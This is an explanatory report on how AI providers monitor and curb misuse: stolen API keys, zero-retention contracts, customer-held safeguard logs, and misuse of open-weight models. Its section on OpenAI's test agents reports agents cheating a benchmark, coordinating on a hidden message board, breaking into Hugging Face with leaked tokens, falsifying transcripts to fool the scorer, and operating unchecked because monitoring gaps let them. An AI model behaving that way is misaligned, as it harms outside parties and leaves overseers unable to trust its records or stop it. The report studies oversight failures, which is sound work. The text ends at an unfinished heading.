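An attacker can hide while still using the provider's servers by sending requests under another customer's name. A business that builds software on an AI model has an API key, a secret string of characters that its software sends with every request to identify the account to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can also send requests, and the provider will record them as the customer's. Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. In both cases, an agent's commands still pass through the provider, but it has either a record under the wrong name or no record at all.

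### A month on other people's keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker working alone for a political cause used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. This is the hacker who placed the password-capturing add-on on victims' websites. Anthropic, which labels the campaign GTG-50029, reports that it ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker collected keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed in software they published, and spread the work across them so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' owners.

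The hacktivist directed a group of agents that scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from several AI models. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Anthropic estimates that the stolen databases totalled 12 to 26 gigabytes. They included lists of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. The agents also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns.

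The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches, and published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. Closing an account cannot stop these searches, because the search engine runs without Claude.

Almost every important step of this campaign passed through Anthropic's systems, yet it lasted a month, twice as long as Anthropic took to notice GTG-1002. Anthropic does not explain how it found the hacktivist, so outsiders can't tell how much of that month was due to the stolen keys.

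Other intruders stole AI keys along with everything else they took in their break-ins. Anthropic banned several such groups, which it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue their attack on a non-profit organisation. One of the criminals also used it to work on his online shop for stolen bank cards, which posed as a French police website. In the log of the customer whose key was stolen, the break-in at the retailer would have looked like the customer's own doing.

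A Russian-speaking criminal tracked as GTG-50020 deliberately tricked an AI company's automated test system into revealing its keys, then continued his attacks with those keys instead of his own. He went on to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Anthropic says that in both cases the keys came from its customers' systems and nobody broke into its own.

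### What the provider can do when the record names a victim

An investigation usually begins with who registered the account, who pays for it and where its requests come from. If the attacker used a stolen key, the registration and payments lead to the key's owner, who is also a victim. If the provider acts on these records, it may ban or report an innocent company.

The record is still useful because it shows which organisations are under attack, so the provider can warn them. It also contains clues about the attacker, though these don't identify a person. Anthropic could tell that the hacktivist spoke French, and it published internet addresses the hacktivist had used, which other organisations can look for in their own logs.

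A provider can detect a stolen key only by comparing a customer's requests with that customer's normal use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief's requests look ordinary one at a time. They may look unusual when viewed together over a week. A retailer that uses its account to answer questions about deliveries has no obvious reason to start testing political parties' websites. But some customers resell access to thousands of users, so requests that would be unusual from a retailer are normal for them.

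A provider that suspects a key has been stolen can cancel it, which stops the thief immediately. Cancelling also stops any software the owner runs on that key, so the provider has a reason to ask the owner first, which takes time. Cancelling one key spares few targets if the attacker holds several, because the attacker can return the same day with another. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys and resellers who switch to new keys as the old ones run out.

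Unlike the provider, the owner knows whether the requests are his, and he can remove the exposed key from his published software and clean an infected computer. One criminal operation installed monitoring software on victims' devices, so when a victim reset his account, the software stole the new login too. Warning the owner is therefore at least as important as cancelling the key.

### When the provider keeps no record

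Providers normally keep business customers' conversations temporarily so they can investigate abuse. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts, answers and results from its automated filters. If OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it leaves prompts and answers out of that customer's logs.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them, and some features need to store data to work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask separately about metadata, safety signals and technical measurements, since a provider can keep these after discarding the conversations.

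Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for zero retention mainly because of their duties to other people. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that gives another company access to its data has to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules on who may see certain information, such as legally privileged papers or drug safety reports, and a provider's abuse investigator is an outsider under those rules. OpenAI's customers have similar worries about health data, financial records and unpublished research.

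The automated filter that still runs under zero retention can block a single plainly dangerous request, but it checks each request in isolation. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Houze of OpenAI gave the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. GTG-1002 and the Iranian spyware developer both divided their work this way. One of the biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved a research platform that reached Claude through partners with zero retention.

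Some invented numbers show how much the filter loses. Suppose one user in a thousand is an intruder, and an intruder is only 1.05 times as likely as an honest customer to send a typical intruder's request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is an intruder is still about 0.1 per cent. If the requests are independent, n of them multiply the odds by 1.05ⁿ, so the chance is about 12 per cent after 100 requests and 95 per cent after 200. Real requests depend on one another, so a real monitor would need more of them to reach the same probabilities.

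The same calculation gives about 0.13 per cent for a person who asks five questions. Stored records therefore help much more against agents, which send long series of requests, than against people who want a little advice. This supports the claim that agents are easier to police, but only if someone stores those requests.

### Which models now require retention

Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them automatically unless its filters have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The policy covers the Mythos class of models, which includes Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and any later model of similar ability. Other Claude models remain available with zero retention.

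Anthropic gives two reasons for retaining logs. Some people try to defeat a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" but does not explain why it should be 30 days. The documented cases fit within that period, some only just. GTG-1002 took two weeks to detect, the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month. If an attacker spread the same work evenly over a year, the logs would hold only about a twelfth of it at any time.

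Anthropic lost goodwill over the policy. According to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company had predicted that it would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The policy was a particular problem for companies that rented Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, because their data never left Amazon. InfoQ (2026) singled out this group in June. Anthropic now says that data retained on Bedrock stays with Amazon. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what the filters flag.

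OpenAI has no such rule covering a whole class of models. It still offers zero retention on its frontier models to approved customers, but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models. Google Cloud warns that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some features of the models it designates "Advanced AI", which include models from Anthropic. Google employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them.

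### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's answer to the customers it had put off is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It announced the system on 1 September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta on 23 November. CX Today's title describes the change as dropping the retention requirement, which is only half right. Metz reported that customers must still keep their conversations with Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, but may now do so in their own cloud accounts. The system works as follows:

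1. The customer sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google. It holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps a log of that access.
2. An employee or an agent sends a request. The usual filters check it, the model answers, and the system moves the conversation to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of the stored conversations. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users asked. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that it runs occasional 15-minute scans.
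4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it writes a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff review the flagged conversations and report back to Anthropic within seven days. Anthropic receives an alert and metadata, but can't open the conversations.

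Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on their own cloud services, and that the data never leaves the cloud company's environment.

The stored records may include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records are protected so that even the customer's own staff can't read them directly. The staff presumably have to find the flagged conversations in their own records, so a customer that keeps none may have little to review.

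The arrangement covers requests through Anthropic's standard programming interface, but not the data that other features store, such as uploaded files, the containers in which Anthropic runs code, and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. It therefore excludes agents that run on Anthropic's own servers, where the company sees the most. It also excludes workspaces configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which leaves out many of the hospitals that most want zero retention.

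The customer can often judge an alert better than the provider, because it knows who had permission to do what. In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to attack the company's own systems. It found potentially risky activity by every one of these staff, but issued no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 runs by ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real, in which an agent had shut down processes belonging to every user of a shared workspace. These are a vendor's figures, since Snowflake plans to offer the detector to its customers.

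Somebody still has to read the alerts. Snowflake now checks about 18,000 agent runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, or fewer than about 36. A bank with its own security department can handle that number, but a small firm may not.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), thirteen days before Anthropic's announcement. Both systems use automated software to compare related conversations and tell the provider only what kind of activity the software found.

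| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Metadata, with no prompts or answers | The category and severity |
| Who reviews the conversations | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share them with OpenAI |

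In August, while Anthropic itself still kept the data, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved to OpenAI's position for customers who adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Gogia also observed that zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

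OpenAI may go further. Metz reported that the company is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from it even while its computers process them. Any screening would then have to happen inside the hidden process, and OpenAI's staff could not review the prompts and answers the software had screened.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both systems assume that the customer wants to stop the misuse. This is reasonable for a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, because the security staff who receive the alert are working against the wrongdoer. When a key is stolen, alerting the customer is better than alerting the provider, because the customer knows at once that the requests are not its own.

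Even so, it might not have caught the hacktivist. His requests were spread over keys from different owners, so each owner's storage would have held only part of the campaign. The software would have had to compare conversations across customers, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports on the beta say it does.

If the customer itself is the wrongdoer, it learns from the alert that the monitor has noticed it and which conversations gave it away, and it can tell Anthropic that the alarm was false. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer lies or fails to answer. Anthropic still has its filters on single requests, and it could close the account because of the alert alone, but it would be doing so without having read any of the conversations. Alerts can also be wrong. Two of the three engineers whom Snowflake's detector flagged were doing ordinary software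 development.

OpenAI can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against a customer with zero retention, who may appeal by sharing the conversations. It can also withdraw zero retention from one customer for a particular model, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. OpenAI may then keep the conversations its filters flag, and its staff may read them. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop, and it can't recover conversations from before the notice.

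The best protection against criminal customers may be that both companies offer these arrangements only to customers they consider eligible. Anthropic designed its version with some of the largest banks and companies in the United States. A group that registers free accounts would not qualify, but a front company might if it looked respectable enough, and the provider would then have little chance of learning what it was doing.

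### The privacy objection

The objection to keeping logs is that, to catch a few people, a provider has to store what everybody writes. Agents make this worse, because an agent's log contains the files it opened and the messages it read as well as the user's questions. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that information about agents becomes information about their users. Stored logs can also be stolen, or a court can order the provider to hand them over. CX Today advises buyers to ask which countries' authorities could access the data.

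Anthropic's main reply is that it restricts who can read the conversations it retains from covered models. Its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feature that shows customers when staff have viewed their content. The feature doesn't record automated processing, so it can't reassure a customer who objects to software reading everything. The company also says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

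Another reply is that the extra logging applies only to the most capable models. This follows the advice of Chan and colleagues to collect more data only where the activity is riskier. But apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse described in Anthropic's September report took place on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the retention rule doesn't cover. The rule is a precaution against what stronger models might make possible, and it would not have added a record in any of the hacking cases described here.

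Customer-held storage answers the objection better than any promise about staff access, since Help Net Security reported that businesses had objected only to who did the reviewing, never to review itself. This storage doesn't satisfy everyone, because the monitor still has to read the conversations to judge them, whoever holds the keys. Outsiders also find it hard to check that a provider or a middleman does what it promises. Abdullahi mentions that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, removed 125 connections from its zero-retention list after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties. When OpenAI first described its system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details, including on how it would handle false alarms.

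None of these arrangements covers individual users. The Next Web points out that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's free and personal plans, and Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans before June. Unlike a large bank, a person who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce can't negotiate over who reads the conversation. The Iranian operator of GTG-30006 worked entirely from free accounts, so a provider that extended zero retention to everyone would also lose its records of people like him.

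## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI itself broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability but had not told them to attack anyone. No malicious user was disguising the work, and OpenAI held the agents' records and could stop the agents without consulting a customer. Of the four conditions for preventing a harm, the case mainly tests whether a readable record existed and whether anyone acted on it in time.

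### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to break in. OpenAI switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet, and found publicly readable login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users.

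OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI risks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board they had improvised on an internal OpenAI server. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

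The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases and messaging platform. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to hacking tests.

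Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. It got much of the detail from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, according to a passage from the company's timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

### When it began and who noticed

Sources give different start dates for the incident because they count from different events. Hugging Face counts from the first action it could recover, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. In its technical report, OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents regained internet access. Wijk and colleagues count from 7 July, when OpenAI started launching the test runs, although the study period OpenAI set for them began on 26 June.

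Agents had also used Hugging Face without permission in May. On 13 May, an agent in training used an exposed login token to search the site for a file. On 26 May, others used exposed tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July break-in.

The best reference point for judging whether anyone acted in time is 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's production machines first returned secret information to an agent. The table shows who knew what before and after that.

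| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing so |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds the server behind the message board compromised | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
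| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, though nobody outside OpenAI could say whose agents they were |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool, without a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI found that its agents were the likely cause |
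| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together exposed the intruders. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. It still did not know which model was behind the attack.

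On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal server, more than eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had removed them. OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident.

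### The warnings that OpenAI received

OpenAI looked at the agents' activity at least three times before the break-in. After an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but the activity may have looked normal because the test was meant to produce hacking.

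On 5 July, the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained full control of the server. They treated this as a security fault, fixed it and reported it to the software's maker. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another OpenAI team had seen an agent using one in late May. Rebuilding the server erased the board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

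Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should" have.

### Why nobody read the records in time

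OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' runs, including the commands, the results and the model's written reasoning, which was often frank. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized". Another described the activity on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. A reader of these transcripts would have recognised the harm far more easily than Anthropic could in the Chinese espionage campaign, where each request looked like routine security work.

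OpenAI also had automated systems, called reasoning monitors, that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before July, they covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The hacking filters were also off, so no person or software checked the transcripts for this kind of behaviour as they accumulated.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. People could not have read them all unaided, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though this also paid for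 analysing the message board.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to read its records, but their filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI similarly had to turn off its hacking filters for Wijk and colleagues. A provider that tightens its filters to stop intruders may therefore also slow down the people investigating them.

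### How far the records could be trusted

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' environments had reset.

Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts. Many assumed that the test's scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter what the transcripts showed. Some replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript listed one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript listed a command that should have printed "REAL" but showed "SPOOFTEST" as the output. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers might have missed a more skilful forgery.

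OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would probably still have caught them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all testing and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more advanced Astra class, it requires them whenever a model uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.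 On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if the team had then stopped the test. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so they ought to do well on this incident. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the company's safeguards or planned fixes, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both.

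OpenAI acknowledges that in August it was still working toward monitoring every workload in which a model uses tools. It was also still building software to halt all tests of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It expects that future incidents may not resemble this one. The rule on pausing will mostly interrupt legitimate tests if most severe alerts turn out to be false, as most of the flags from Snowflake's detector did, and staff who keep stopping legitimate tests may become slower to stop a test when the next alert comes.

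### How long disclosure took

Hugging Face announced the incident publicly three days after cutting the agents off, before it had finished working out whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it on 20 July. Most of the delay came in the roughly eight weeks before that discovery, after an agent was seen on the internet in late May.

Manifold Security counted 59 public incidents involving AI agents, with a median of 70 days to disclosure. The firm sells security, so it benefits if such delays look alarming, and its count omits undisclosed incidents. The length of a delay also depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's announcement came 10 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but 70 days after one of them left the first message for other agents on 12 May.

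By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, but it did not know whether a criminal was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but left it unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. If OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its models sooner, Hugging Face could have named OpenAI to the police from the start.

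The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR's own investigation was not fully independent, since OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

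### What carries over to deliberate misuse

OpenAI's agents ran without protections that a criminal's agents would have faced. OpenAI says the filters on its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym requests as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In this respect, the case makes a provider look less able to stop agents than it would be if a customer were running them.

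Two of OpenAI's other reassurances apply less well when the user is a criminal. The company found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions. But that finding covers break-ins that nobody wanted, not ones a criminal asks for. OpenAI also offers a reviewing model that checks risky commands and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined, but a criminal could confirm any command it asked about.

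In other respects, OpenAI had advantages it would not have with a customer's agents. No privacy contract prevented it from reading the transcripts. It had set each agent's task, so it knew that none of the tasks included breaking into Hugging Face. The agents' frank reasoning would also be less useful against a criminal, because an agent whose user claims to be a hired security tester, as the espionage group did with Claude, has less reason to write that its work is unauthorised.

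The volume of records and the speed of the attack both carry over fully. The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's machine at 04:38 on 11 July and were running their own commands there by 16:07. A provider that pages its staff and pauses the work within an hour could interrupt an attack like this, but one that takes up to two weeks to detect it, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign, could not.

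The attack also supports the argument that an agent's user depends on the model to keep going. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The main coordinators of the attack were among them, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But the remaining agents still copied private source code the following night. Stopping an agent also does not remove the keys it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys that the earlier ones had left on OpenAI's server and used them to regain full control of it.

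## AI that runs on the attacker's own machines

OpenAI could end its agents' attack on Hugging Face by stopping the agents, because it hosted the models they ran on. No company can do this when an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases a model's files permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban the model's users, or to withdraw the model. Anyone who has the files can also remove the model's safeguards. Honest users also benefit from running models themselves, because they can keep all their data on their own premises, as many of the businesses that asked for zero data retention wanted to do.

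### A surveillance platform that outlasted the ban

Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-50027, found that a single subscriber had used Claude to do most of the platform's engineering. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital.

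The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric register. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

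Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work with Claude. The ban did not affect the platform, because it runs on site with local models. Anthropic also writes that the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers. This is consistent with the platform using local models if Claude wrote and tested the dossier component and a local model now runs it.

If the platform had sent each dossier request to Claude, Anthropic would have had a list of the people under surveillance and could have cut off all the dossiers with one ban. Instead, Anthropic saw only the work of building the platform. That work should still have been easier to judge than most, because few honest developers ask to have the warrant check removed from a phone interception system. Anthropic doesn't say when the work began or when it noticed, so it's unclear whether an earlier ban would have left the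 platform unfinished. The ANSE has lost Claude's help with repairs and new features, but the consultant can turn to another company's model.

The mobile operators are better placed than Anthropic to notice the interception because it happens on their networks, but they need the state's permission to do business. The courts would have seen every warrant application, but the platform's design bypasses them.

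Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in China, which it labels GTG-17002. A defence researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and suppress its air defences. The researcher then connected the software to a model hosted on an internal network. Anthropic saw the software's default scenario change to 12 targets in Taiwan, but could not see what the internal model did with the software. Military planners have good reason to keep real plans off an American company's servers, so other users with secret work may well also build software with Claude and run it with a private model.

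### Drones that would choose their own targets

GTG-27005 was a Russian project to build a swarm of explosive drones, each carrying a small language model that would decide when to attack, observe or return to base. This model could select targets, including people, without any human decision. Other software would steer the drone to its target by camera and give the order to detonate. A small team, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to write and test the software.

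The team trained the drones' image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet, classing its contents as "enemy" or "friendly". Its demonstrations used a fixed strike point in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that it had funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, and does not consider the team a state entity.

The team tested the swarm in simulation. It also loaded the low-level software onto real circuit boards and set up the small computers that run such drones. Anthropic mentions no test flight or use in combat, but either could have happened, because Anthropic could see only what the team did with Claude, and nothing after it banned the accounts.

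The work began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped by August, so the team had at most about three and a half months. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Claude Code saved its output in the team's own files, so the team still has whatever work was finished. The Yemeni rocket cell that Anthropic also banned had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

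A provider would have nothing to record or block once a drone of this kind was finished, and jamming the drone's radio link would not stop its onboard model. The company that rented the team graphics processors for training was involved earlier, but it would have had to inspect the team's files to learn that the training images came from a war. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but the hardware recovered from an attack drone is often wreckage.

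### A ransomware prototype with its own model

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET (2025) had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen the software in any real attack. PromptLock was a prototype from New York University. The researchers had uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking its origin, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET learned of the mistake two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

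*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that carries instructions in plain English instead of ready-made attack code. The program sends them to a language model one task at a time, runs the short scripts that come back, and returns the results so that the model can correct its mistakes. An agent that uses a provider's model follows the same loop, but here the attacker controls the server that runs the model.

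Raz and colleagues gave two reasons for using open-weight models. Commercial providers block requests related to ransomware and may cancel the API key or suspend the account. Also, anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open-weight model and repeat the attack without relying on another company. The team ran two of OpenAI's open-weight models, about 14 and 65 gigabytes in size, on a server with two professional graphics processors.

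The researchers ran the prototype 30 times, ten times each on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They planted ten sensitive files in each run. The larger model identified 69 per cent of them on average, and the smaller model 63 per cent. On the company server, encryption worked in nine of ten runs with the larger model and eight of ten with the smaller.

Getting past the models' safety training took no special tricks, because each model was given only one harmless-looking task at a time. The training still had some effect on the larger model, which often refused to read the sensitive files and succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent. An attacker could use the smaller model for that step, and no provider would see the refusals.

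The experiment covers only part of an attack. Raz and colleagues assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine, and they did not try to spread it or hide it from security software. iTnews reported that the program didn't work outside the laboratory. SecurityWeek wrote that a PromptLock attack would need several conditions that typical networks are unlikely to meet, and its first concern was Ollama, the program that serves the model. In the experiments, the model ran on a separate machine that the program reached over a network, so an attacker could host the model himself, although ESET's statement that the model ran "locally" could suggest that the victim's computer had to hold it.

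The attack therefore needs only an outgoing internet connection from the victim. The program has to contact its model at nearly every step, so a firewall that blocks the connection stops the attack. In this design the attack still depends on continued access to a model, but the victim's network administrator, not the provider, can cut off that access.

### An agent that its target recorded

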